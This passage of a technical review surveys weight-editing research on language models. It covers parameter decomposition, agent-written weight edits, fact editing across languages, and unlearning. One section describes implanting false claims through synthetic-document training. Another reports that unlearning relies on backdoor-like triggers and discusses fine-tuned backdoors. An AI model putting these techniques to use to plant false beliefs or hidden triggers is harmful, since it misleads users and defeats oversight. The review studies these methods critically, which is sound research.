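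The ratios make ASPD's edits look more precise than they are. Its localisation score for single targets in Qwen was 0.053, so about 95% of the change fell on features the edit wasn't meant to change. PD Transcoder scored 0.050 on the same test. ASPD's ratio is much higher mainly because its random deletions scored so low. VPD scored 0.020, so ASPD's score was less than three times as high, not seven times.

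VPD may have failed to train on the larger models. Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which a piece fires and one on which a different piece fires, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD scored 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, where guessing would score 0.20. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, left the original form of VPD out of their main comparison because it did not reproduce single matrices accurately enough. Cao and colleagues suggest that a training signal from the model's final output is too indirect for a matrix deep inside a large model. Poor training can't explain everything, because on GPT-2 VPD's pieces were somewhat interpretable, at 0.37, and deletions were still no better than chance.

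The value of training for separate removal is also unclear. Adding a random version of the ablation loss to PD Transcoder lowered its single-target ratio in all three models, from 3.0 to 0.6 in GPT-2. But removing the ablation losses from VPD + internal also lowered its ratios. Cao and colleagues left these losses out of ASPD, though they still think parts that can be removed in any combination would be valuable.

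A more basic objection to the score is that it depends on another learned dictionary. Cao and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately, so ASPD isn't scored on its own features. But the autoencoder has the same general design as the encoder inside ASPD, so the score may favour methods like ASPD. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately didn't design VPD to preserve hidden activations, because they regard some of them as noise that never affects the output. The score would count a change in that noise as a side effect. It also leaves out tokens on which no target is active, where most of the side effects that matter to an editor would occur. The KL divergences in the emoticon and numpy experiments cover such tokens and need no dictionary, so they are better measures of specificity.

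### Whether another run would find the same pieces

Two VPD runs on the same model only partly agree. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in the other, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for output vectors, 0.52 for input vectors and 0.28 for whole pieces. Before training, the figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement is real. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time agreed more closely, at 0.81. The number of pieces the model used was more stable, and hardly changed when eight times as many slots were allowed.

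Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a single correct decomposition may not exist. They argue that neural networks have so many equivalent ways of doing the same thing that many decompositions may be equally faithful, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. This is a reasonable answer for a single edit, since one can test the edited model directly. But it weakens any claim that a behaviour is located in a particular piece, for the same reason that Wang and Veitch's equally good edits at random attention heads did.

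Some disagreement is harmless in principle. A mechanism that needs two dimensions, like the identity matrix in the toy model, can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and only their sum is meaningful. Editing one piece alone would be arbitrary, so an editor should treat the two as a unit. VPD includes a clustering step that groups pieces used on the same tokens, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it and did little to tune it.

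The VPD loss does not depend on the stored axes of the residual stream, so the coordinate-change test isn't the source of the problem. If a rotation Q of the residual stream turns an input matrix W into WQᵀ, each piece UVᵀ becomes U(QV)ᵀ. The new pieces have the same effect on every input as the old ones, and Δ keeps its size, so the loss stays the same. Rescaling the neurons of a gated MLP would change the size of Δ, but the other four terms of the loss need not change.

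### Larger models and sparse factors

VPD's inventors have fully decomposed only tiny language models, and they list scaling first among the work to be done. Other methods have been applied to larger models. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. Removing a pair of pieces that one attention head uses to avoid repeating a name largely suppressed the associated attention pattern. In multi-billion-parameter models, they decomposed one matrix at a time.

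Yan and colleagues' sparse weight decomposition approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices with few nonzero entries, without training a second network. Each coordinate between these two matrices is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method minimises the error in the original matrix's output on a sample of real activations, under a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. At equal accuracy, it needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD used. Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, but this required fine-tuning the nonzero entries as well.

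A single unit is easy to change because its contribution is one term in a sum. Fixing its activation at the average value removes the part of that contribution that varies with the input and leaves the other terms unchanged. Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on a task, then test how well the model performs the task when only the top units vary with the input, and how much worse it performs when those units are fixed. These tests show which units a task depends on, but they don't measure whether those units can be removed without harming the model's predictions on other text, and nothing in the training objective encourages that property.

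The product only approximates W, so replacing W with it introduces approximation error. Keeping W and adding only the change in one unit would avoid this error, much as SCAN does with transcoder features.

Sparse weight decomposition depends on the axes in which the weights are stored in a way that VPD does not. Rotating the residual stream generally makes a vector with only a few nonzero entries dense, so the decomposition would produce different units for a rotated copy of the model. Sparse connections are a natural choice on the neuron side of an MLP matrix, but on the residual side, a unit that touches only a few coordinates is simple mainly in how the computer stores it.

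## Edits written by another language model

In weight-space programming, a language model chooses the basis for an edit and writes the rule that computes it, work that people did in the methods described so far. The model inspects another network's weights, usually by running code on them, and changes them without gradient training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term, along with experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights.

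Their best-known experiment concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it hits the token limit. Astra had practice problems, a Python session with the model's weights, and 50 forward passes, each of which could run the model on a large batch of texts. Its final edit changed the output columns of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. A column has 1,024 entries, so this came to 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the scores from the experiment's documentation:

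| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

### How Astra reversed the loop direction

The released logs show how Astra arrived at the edit. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the steps.

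1. **Write contrasting texts.** Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each.
2. **Find the direction.** It ran all eight through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The average over the looping texts minus the average over the productive ones, scaled to unit length, is the loop direction u.
3. **Reverse it.** In the chosen neurons, Astra replaced each output column w_j with w_j − α(u·w_j)u.

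With α = 1, this is the directional projection that SWEET uses. Astra's final α was 6, so a neuron that wrote an amount a along u before the edit now writes −5a. These neurons pushed the stream towards looping before the edit, and now they push it away from looping five times as hard.

Astra reached this setting by trial and error on training problems, where the unedited model scored about 9%:

| α | Columns edited in each layer | Accuracy |
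|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 3,584 | 33% |
| 2 | all 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | all 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

The 64 columns were those that wrote most along u on looping text. Each row used a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between rows may be noise. As a control, Astra edited along a random direction, which gave 12.5%. This control is weak unless Astra scaled the edit up, because a column usually has only a small component along a random direction, and removing it barely changes the weights.

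Finding u took 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

### What the higher score means

Takehi and colleagues say that stopping the loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out, but doesn't make it better at mathematics. Switching thinking mode off has much the same effect. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent run of the unedited model with thinking off, its default setting. The model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the length limit. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. That is true, but the edit still repairs only one mode of a model that already worked in another.

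The failure on Gemma 3 270M supports the same conclusion. This Google model rarely loops, and only 8.5% of its answers hit the limit before editing. Astra's edits raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain described in Astra's report as "not established".

The repair also took a lot of searching. The edited Qwen model scored 12.3% with 10 forward passes and 14.1% with 25, and over 86% of answers still hit the limit in both cases. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that each budget had only one run and that instruction-following was worse with 25 passes than with 10. The loop fix itself seems repeatable, since *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites replications in which other frontier models also found it.

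### The coordinates in which the fix is small

The edit looks like a neuron edit, because it changes whole columns belonging to particular neurons. For a token with hidden activations h_j, what it adds to the layer's output is

−6su, where s = Σ_j h_j(u·w_j), summed over the 64 neurons

So each layer receives a rank-one edit, and the neurons only set its strength.

The number of changed weights depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Each layer's edit changes 65,536 stored numbers. If we rotate the stream so that u becomes its first axis, the same edit changes 64 numbers, because it affects only the first entry of each column. The two edited models compute the same function, so the figure of 0.016% partly reflects the choice of coordinates in which the weights are stored.

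Astra's procedure passes the coordinate-change test, so the edit doesn't rely on the residual axes having any meaning.

It doesn't seem to need those 64 neurons either. Barry noticed that once u is fixed, choosing the neurons and their strengths is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Write the edit as uvᵀ, where v has one entry per neuron. The program minimises Σ|v_j| subject to two kinds of constraint:

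- v·h ≤ −δ for tokens deep inside a loop, so that the edit pushes them away from u
- |v·h| ≤ ε for tokens from before any loop begins, so that the edit barely touches them

No v satisfies every constraint, so the program adds a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values tends to set most of them to zero. Barry kept the eight neurons per layer with the largest effect and solved again. Each solution took about a minute.

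| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, Barry's u | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

Barry's own direction came from the model's real outputs, which a simple repetition detector sorted into looping and productive text. Both linear-program edits used the layers Astra had chosen, so they replace only Astra's search for v, not its search for the layers. Unlike Astra's rule, the linear program fails the coordinate-change test for rescaling neurons, because halving a neuron's activations doubles the entry of v needed for the same effect, which doubles the penalty for using that neuron.

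Barry also reports that a steering vector does the same job. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the edit as a special case of activation steering in which the push has a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Training the vector that sets this strength made the edit even more effective. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real outputs, so the choice of contrast data was a real contribution.

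On average, the edit is closer to a fixed steering vector than to a loop detector, though its strength varies a good deal from token to token. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) measured how much the 64 neurons write along u. In layer 15 the average was 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on reasoning that finished normally, and in layer 19 it was 0.129 and 0.091. The edit multiplies these amounts by a constant, so its average push on normal reasoning is 64% to 71% as strong as on loops. That ratio would be 100% for a fixed steering vector and 0% for a perfect loop detector.

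The evidence therefore favours the residual direction over the neurons as the coordinates in which Astra's edit is local. However, Syed found that the directions written in the two layers are closely related but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, ignoring sign, or an angle of about 32 degrees.

### Other places to stop the same loops

An edit confined to one direction doesn't show that looping depends on that direction alone. Syed stopped the loops differently, by fine-tuning only the weights with the largest gradients on correct answers that the model had written with thinking off. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the model's MATH-500 score in thinking mode from 15.4% to 39.0%.

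Syed also trained weights at random positions:

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The choice of position hardly mattered for edits about the size of Astra's. An edit of 130,000 weights isn't small for this behaviour, even if it is a tiny share of the model, and its success is weak evidence of where the behaviour is located.

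The smaller edits have a pattern. In the 1,398-weight edit, 64% of the weights lie in four columns of the attention output matrices in the first three layers. Each column multiplies a channel whose activation is almost constant; one such channel has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. If a channel stays near μ, adding Δ to its output column adds roughly μΔ to the residual stream at every token. Bias terms would normally supply such constants, but Qwen3.5's linear layers have none, so the gradient-based edit uses these columns instead.

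To test this, Syed trained an edit only in those four columns, then tried to reproduce its effect by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. The results suggest that the edit acted mostly as a steering vector. On 96 problems, the model's accuracy was 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the edited weights and 11.5% with neither. The match wasn't complete, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edited weights.

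These vectors are nearly perpendicular to u, with cosines of at most 0.10. On looping text, Astra's edit reduced the stream's cosine similarity to u at layer 15 from 0.214 to 0.065, while Syed's reduced it only to 0.206. So an edit can stop the loops while barely changing the stream's similarity to the loop direction.

Syed's edit makes the model finish early, while Astra's lets it reason at length. With a 4,096-token limit, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% under Takehi and colleagues' sampling settings and Astra's scored 6.7%, but with a 32,768-token limit, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Adding Syed's larger edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

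Astra itself found yet another site when Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the search three times on the same model. All three edits changed the MLP output matrix in layer 23:

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023, in one column | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572, as a rank-one edit | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

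The first is an edit to a single neuron, like the one that reduced repetition loops in Gemma 4. The model has 24 layers, so if the numbering starts from zero, the neuron's layer, 23, is the last. In that case, only the final normalisation and the output matrix process what the neuron writes. The edit can only raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens, so it can affect the reasoning only through the text the model has written so far. This mechanism is very different from turning the stream away from u in the middle of the network.

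Effects on other tests suggest that these edits mostly remove a general obstacle. The one-neuron mathematics edit raised the score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points gained from Astra's edit written specifically for SciBench.

### Reading raw weights and running the model

Takehi and colleagues describe their results as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the experiments use different techniques. Astra worked directly from the raw numbers, without tools, only in the experiments on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the Qwen edit also relied on running the model.

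Astra correctly identified which game each of four small networks had been trained to play. The stored axes of those networks had a known meaning. As Maier points out, the inputs were grid cells with channels for the player, moving objects and rewards, so a row of large weights along the bottom edge suggested a paddle. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites a finding that permuting the labels breaks language models' readings of small image networks, which suggests that such readings depend heavily on how the coordinates are laid out.

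The residual stream of a language model has no such layout, so Astra measured how activations differed between two sets of texts, as a human researcher would.

### Separating the agent's contribution

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its editing agent was necessary. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and the paper compares each result with random edits of the same shape and with an instruction in the prompt.

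One task was to improve the model's answers to differential equations as measured by BLEU, which scores how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with polynomial right-hand sides. Koltcov and colleagues also substituted each solution back into its equation, without showing the agent the results, and found that the share of correct solutions hadn't changed. The edit had changed the style of the answers, bringing their notation into line with the references, for example in where the braces go. This was still useful, because asking for that notation in the prompt didn't have the same effect.

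On a second task, sorting short comments into seven emotions, the agent's edits raised the F1 score, averaged over the classes, from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. When Koltcov and colleagues instead fitted a simple linear classifier and wrote it into the weight rows the agent had selected, the score was 0.424. Once the agent had selected the rows, a standard method could therefore compute the edit about as well as the agent could.

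Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, draws the same line between planning an edit and computing it. Yao's system computes edits with fixed formulas from activations recorded in forward passes. Its main formula is

D = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where the columns of X are the inputs to a layer and those of R are the changes wanted in its output. This is MEMIT's update with C replaced by the identity. An editor can bring back a term like C by including text that should stay fixed, with a target change of zero.

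On a matched set of tasks from OpenWSP, a benchmark for weight-space programming, the formulas alone scored 81.07, compared with 75.73 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Yao then gave the same tools to two weaker agents:

| Agent | Writing its own scripts | With standard linear-algebra tools | With Yao's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1 | 10.33 | 29.88 | 65.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.37 | 0.74 | 39.56 |

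These agents evidently went wrong in large part on the calculation. But the formulas need examples or measurements that show what should change, and Yao leaves open-ended tasks, such as adding a skill without any examples, to language models.

### Writing examples into the weights

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests whether an editor can make a model do a task without examples in the prompt when the model otherwise needs them. The six tasks included giving antonyms, translating words into French and doubling numbers. The editor received 16 worked examples and the exact format of the test prompts.

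The unedited Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0% to 3% without examples and averaged 89.3% with them. The table gives results without examples in the prompt, counting only the runs that the editors finished:

| Method | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,358,075 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6% |
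| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 4,358,143 | 88.2% |
| LoRA | 22,020,064 | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 494,018,107 | 86.5% |

None of the differences in accuracy between the editors and fine-tuning is statistically reliable. Counting unfinished runs lowers Opus's accuracy to 80.5%. The editors also had an advantage, because their training already covered antonyms and French and they often added their own examples to the 16 provided. With only those 16, Gemini averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, while the fine-tuning methods scored between 86.5% and 88.2%.

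The weight counts exaggerate the size of the rank-one update, which about 5,800 numbers specify completely, fewer than the 8,512 that Fable typically set.

In 89 of the 138 runs whose strategy Skianis and Likas classified, the editor mainly injected a task vector, the shift that examples in the prompt cause in the residual stream at the last token. The sparsest edits put this vector, v, into a few MLP neurons that had been almost inactive. For such a neuron, the editor set both input rows to αk, where k detects the end of a prompt in the test format, and the output column to v/(α σ(α)), where σ is the gate's nonlinearity. Given an input x, the neuron then adds exactly v when k·x = 1 and roughly (k·x)²v when the match is weak.

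The neuron basis matters for this edit, unlike for the loop fix. A rank-one change to the output matrix has a linear trigger, so half a match adds half the vector, whereas this neuron adds about a quarter. Adding the vector everywhere, with no detector, nearly tripled perplexity, but adding it with a detector left perplexity unchanged.

But the detectors respond more to the prompt's format than to the task. Their median activation was 6.1 on the task being edited, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. When the prompt used a question-and-answer format instead, accuracy fell to 13% with Fable's edits, compared with 48% with rank-one fine-tuning and 89% with examples in the prompt. Telling the editor that it would be scored on four formats raised its average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but the median edit then changed 8.7 million weights. Accuracy on five other formats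 was only 20.9%.

These small edits are unusually easy to check. Skianis and Likas took 47 of them and applied only the part they could identify as a neuron adding the task vector. In 37 cases, this kept at least 90% of the accuracy. Five others contained such a neuron, but their accuracy came from different changes, so finding a readable part in an edit doesn't prove that the edit depends on it.

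In a comparison of fine-tuning, feature-guided edits and agent-written edits on a particle-physics network rather than a language model, the agents also built a new detector upstream instead of changing the components that analysis had located. An agent's edit can therefore succeed without confirming an earlier account of where a model computes a behaviour.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Results are less consistent in larger models. Skianis and Likas had Gemini edit Qwen2.5-7B on tasks such as counting the letters in a word. Its six finished edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA, mainly because Gemini worked out the spelling rules itself and wrote them into the weights. One of these edits changed 7.06 billion weights, most of the model. An unfinished edit to the 14-billion-parameter version scored 99% on naming a word's last letter but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over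 10,000.

Across all the edited models, damage increased with the size of the edit. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but five of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

Hu and colleagues' searches suggest that editing a model without an obvious fault may improve it little. On Qwen3.5-9B, Astra's edits improved instruction-following by 1.85 points and SciBench by 3.03. Its best mathematics edit gained 29.69 points on the development problems but lost 0.35 on MATH-500, where the unedited model already scored 97.70%. Astra discarded that edit, and it kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches across both model sizes.

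## Changes that should spread: related facts, other languages and removal

Claude Fable's task-vector edits worked in one prompt format and mostly failed in another, so they changed too little. Edits to facts often fail in the same way. Under the fourth premise of targeted editing, a change should reach everything that follows from it. A model corrected to say that Burundi's capital is Gitega should also answer "Burundi" when asked which country has Gitega as its capital, including in French.

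### Questions that take more than one step

Two benchmarks from 2023 include such consequences in their scores. RippleEdits tests facts that follow from an edit, either logically or in combination with another fact, as well as facts that should stay fixed. MQuAKE has questions that chain several facts together, at least one of which the editor has changed. Yao and colleagues proposed a similar measure, portability. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues report that editing methods scored about 90% on rewordings in those tests but only about 50% on portability.

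ROME's formula suggests two reasons. The question about Humphrey contains his name, so the edit applies, but ROME chose the vector it writes so that the model would say "Harvard", and later layers may not be able to use that vector to look up where Harvard is. A question about "the capital of the country that contains Bujumbura" never mentions "Burundi", so the edit applies only if some other token's key resembles the key for "Burundi" at the edited layer. The model may not work out which country the question means until a later layer, which is too late for the edit to apply.

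### Reversals and synonyms

Niu and colleagues' symmetry and synonymy tests show both problems. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, at least 96% of ROME's edits produced the new answer to the original prompt, but scores on both tests were much lower. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

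ROME could hardly have passed the symmetry test. The edit was to a fact about Canada, but the subject of the reversed prompt is "Rome", and ROME makes the change that least disturbs the outputs for keys other than Canada's, including Rome's. A specificity test made of facts about Rome would count the answer "Canada" as damage, although the symmetry test requires it.

In a synonymy example, an edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", which end in different tokens and so probably have different keys. The scored version of the test changed a person's field of work and then asked about their occupation. If the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras changes to linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. His name is in both prompts, so both should trigger the edit. A failure is therefore more likely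 to come from the vector, which ROME fitted to produce "linguistics".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results support this description of what ROME writes, but they are weaker evidence about what the weights held before the edit. A model could store a fact in a form it uses to answer many questions, even if an edit to that fact works for only one.

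### Editing in English, asking in Hindi

Translated questions are a useful test because the right answer is rarely in doubt. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English, then asked about them in four other languages (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the Llama model ranked the new answer above the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

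Their explanation uses the same leakage formula as before, except that here the editor wants the edit to leak. Let r₁ be the correction that the English edit writes, and r₂ the correction that an edit made directly in Hindi would write. At the Hindi key, the English edit adds s·r₁, where s is the share that leaks onto that key. Now split r₂ into a multiple of r₁ and a perpendicular remainder, so that r₂ = γr₁ + p. The shortfall is then

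|r₂ − s·r₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − s)² + |p|² / |r₁|²

The first term is zero if the trigger fires at the right strength. The second doesn't depend on s, so a better trigger can't reduce it.

Verma and colleagues measured these quantities for ROME at layer 20 of the Llama model. They then fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 so that the same fact would produce similar hidden activations in different languages, and measured again:

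| Language | Share reaching the key (s), before and after | Perpendicular part (\|p\|/\|r₁\|), before and after | Efficacy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.86 | 72.6, 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.95 | 49.6, 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.02, 0.52 | 0.88, 0.94 | 46.7, 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.09, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.96 | 33.6, 39.5 |

Based on these averages, the perpendicular part made up over 90% of the squared shortfall in every language before the fine-tuning. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain its size. For 82 facts, Verma and colleagues used information from the other language to pick the layer with the smallest perpendicular part for each fact, and that part still averaged between 0.77 and 0.80.

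The fine-tuning made the trigger fire far more strongly in all four languages, but efficacy rose in only two and fell by 11 points in German, so getting the trigger to fire isn't enough to make an edit work. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of inference, by 4 to 8 points.

I'd be wary, though, of reading the perpendicular part as the size of the remaining problem.

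The vector r₂ came from one particular search, and a quite different vector might produce the right Hindi answer equally well. The shortfall also correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.22) with how much worse the English edit did than an edit made in the other language.

ROME's efficacy scores are hard to interpret too. In English, only 50.8% of its CounterFact edits succeeded, fewer than in German. Since only about 3% of an average edit reached the Hindi key, the edits probably contributed little to the Hindi score of 49.6%. The unedited model may already have given many of the new answers a higher probability than the original ones.

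### Weight edits and synthetic documents

An editor can also describe the consequences of a change and train the model on the description. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and prompting. They used 24 false claims, from plausible recent news to "gravity follows an inverse cube law", and they usually implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true.

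- **Prompting.** A language model wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** A language model broke the universe context into single-sentence facts, each with a subject and an old and new answer.
- **Synthetic documents.** The researchers trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that fit the universe context, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

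The tests covered much more than rewordings. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the model was told that its training had included something false, it was asked to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

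AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the others. Prompted models applied the claims in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents applied the claims and kept them when challenged, except for the least plausible ones. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

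Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model and trained linear classifiers on its activations to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a small weight change. The synthetic documents contained far more text about each claim's consequences than AlphaEdit's input, which was a list of short facts in a form that suits some claims badly. Training on paraphrases of the universe context generalised less well, so the variety of the documents mattered a great deal. LoRA's change to each matrix is also low-rank. The advantage may therefore come more from what the researchers taught the model than from how many weights they changed.

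Synthetic documents also have a specificity problem. Models trained without the web pages and a tag at the start of each document mentioned the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

### Who decides what should follow

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues object that what should follow from an edit is often undefined. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, it is unclear whether the year would be a different length or something else would keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues also raise this question, and the universe context partly answers it by letting the editor specify which consequences hold. However, the editor then has to write a description of a world instead of a single fact.

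Niu and colleagues respond by testing grammar, where pairing a sentence with an ungrammatical version of it gives a clearly defined target. They used ROME to change "are" to "is" after "the authors". The change didn't carry over to "the pilots", which they count as a failure. But the request could mean either that English has a new rule or that "authors" has become an exception, so it is again unclear whether the change should spread.

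The objection matters most for invented facts, which fill datasets like CounterFact. It matters less for real changes, such as Burundi moving its capital, because one can look up what else changed. It also has little force against some of the failures above, since an edit about toothache should apply to tooth pain whatever else follows from it.

### Spreading to the wrong facts

An edit can fail to change related facts that should change with it, and still alter facts that should stay the same. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *KnowledgeSmith* by arranging facts in a hierarchy. In one example, "What is the DNA double helix?" is at the root, its effect on molecular biology is in the middle, and the year of its discovery is a leaf. They changed facts at each level with AlphaEdit and with ReLearn, an unlearning method, in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters,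 using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. They then used multiple-choice questions to test the changed fact, its reversal, chains of facts that included it, and facts that should have stayed the same.

Edits tended to spread too far, especially edits to facts near the root, while unlearning tended to spread too little. Editing worked better with few examples but made models less reliable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions. With more data, local changes could start to contradict the model's other answers.

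These findings are compatible with AlphaEdit's failure to spread edits in Slocum and colleagues' tests, because a weight edit spreads to similar keys, and facts with similar keys need not follow from one another. Some of the over-spreading may be general damage, since AlphaEdit had effectively stopped working after 5,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's tests. Luo and colleagues set up ReLearn to replace old facts with new ones, so their comparison provides little evidence about whether unlearning can erase a fact outright.

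### Knowledge that is hidden instead of removed

Removal needs to spread further than any other change, because hazardous knowledge that a developer wants a model to lose shouldn't be available in any wording or language. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained with various unlearning methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original to find out how the method had lowered test scores and whether the model still contained the facts.

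Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning that generalised seemed to rely on something like a backdoor, which switches the model to different behaviour when a trigger appears. ROME and MEMIT similarly suppress an old fact without erasing it. A low score on questions about a subject is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer has the knowledge.

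*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also argues that models aren't organised in a way that lets one cut out a capability after training. It bases this on a review of earlier work, in which unlearning proved easy to undo.

Shone and Dunlap's other case study suggests why cutting might be difficult. They compared original models with fine-tuned versions, including some with backdoors, some with emergent misalignment, and some that had acquired a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Fine-tuning had reused functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so zeroing those neurons would remove both the new behaviour and whatever they did before. An editor who has the original weights could instead reverse fine-tuning's changes, but knowledge from pretraining can't be removed this way.

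### A wrong basis, or no compact basis

There are two explanations for why small edits fail to spread. The edit may use the wrong basis, and a small change along better-chosen directions would reach all the consequences. Or the model may handle the consequences separately, so that the change isn't compact in any basis.

The rank of an edit helps to tell them apart. Suppose that n prompts should change, that their keys at the edited matrix are the columns of K, and that the corrections they need are the columns of R. An edit D that makes all the corrections exactly must satisfy

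DK = R, so rank(D) ≥ rank(R)

If the keys are linearly independent, there is an edit with the same rank as R. Changing the coordinates of the residual stream or the hidden activations multiplies R or K by an invertible matrix, which doesn't change the rank of R. The minimum rank of the edit is therefore the same in every basis, unlike the number of weights or neurons it changes. If English, German and Hindi need three independent corrections, a single rank-one edit to that matrix can't supply them all in any basis.

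Many different corrections can produce the same answer, so corrections found separately may look more independent than they need to be. A fair test would search for all the corrections together, at the lowest rank that works, and then check consequences left out of the search. If a low rank were also enough for those consequences, the problem would lie in how earlier methods chose their directions. But if every new consequence needed another direction, a better basis wouldn't help.

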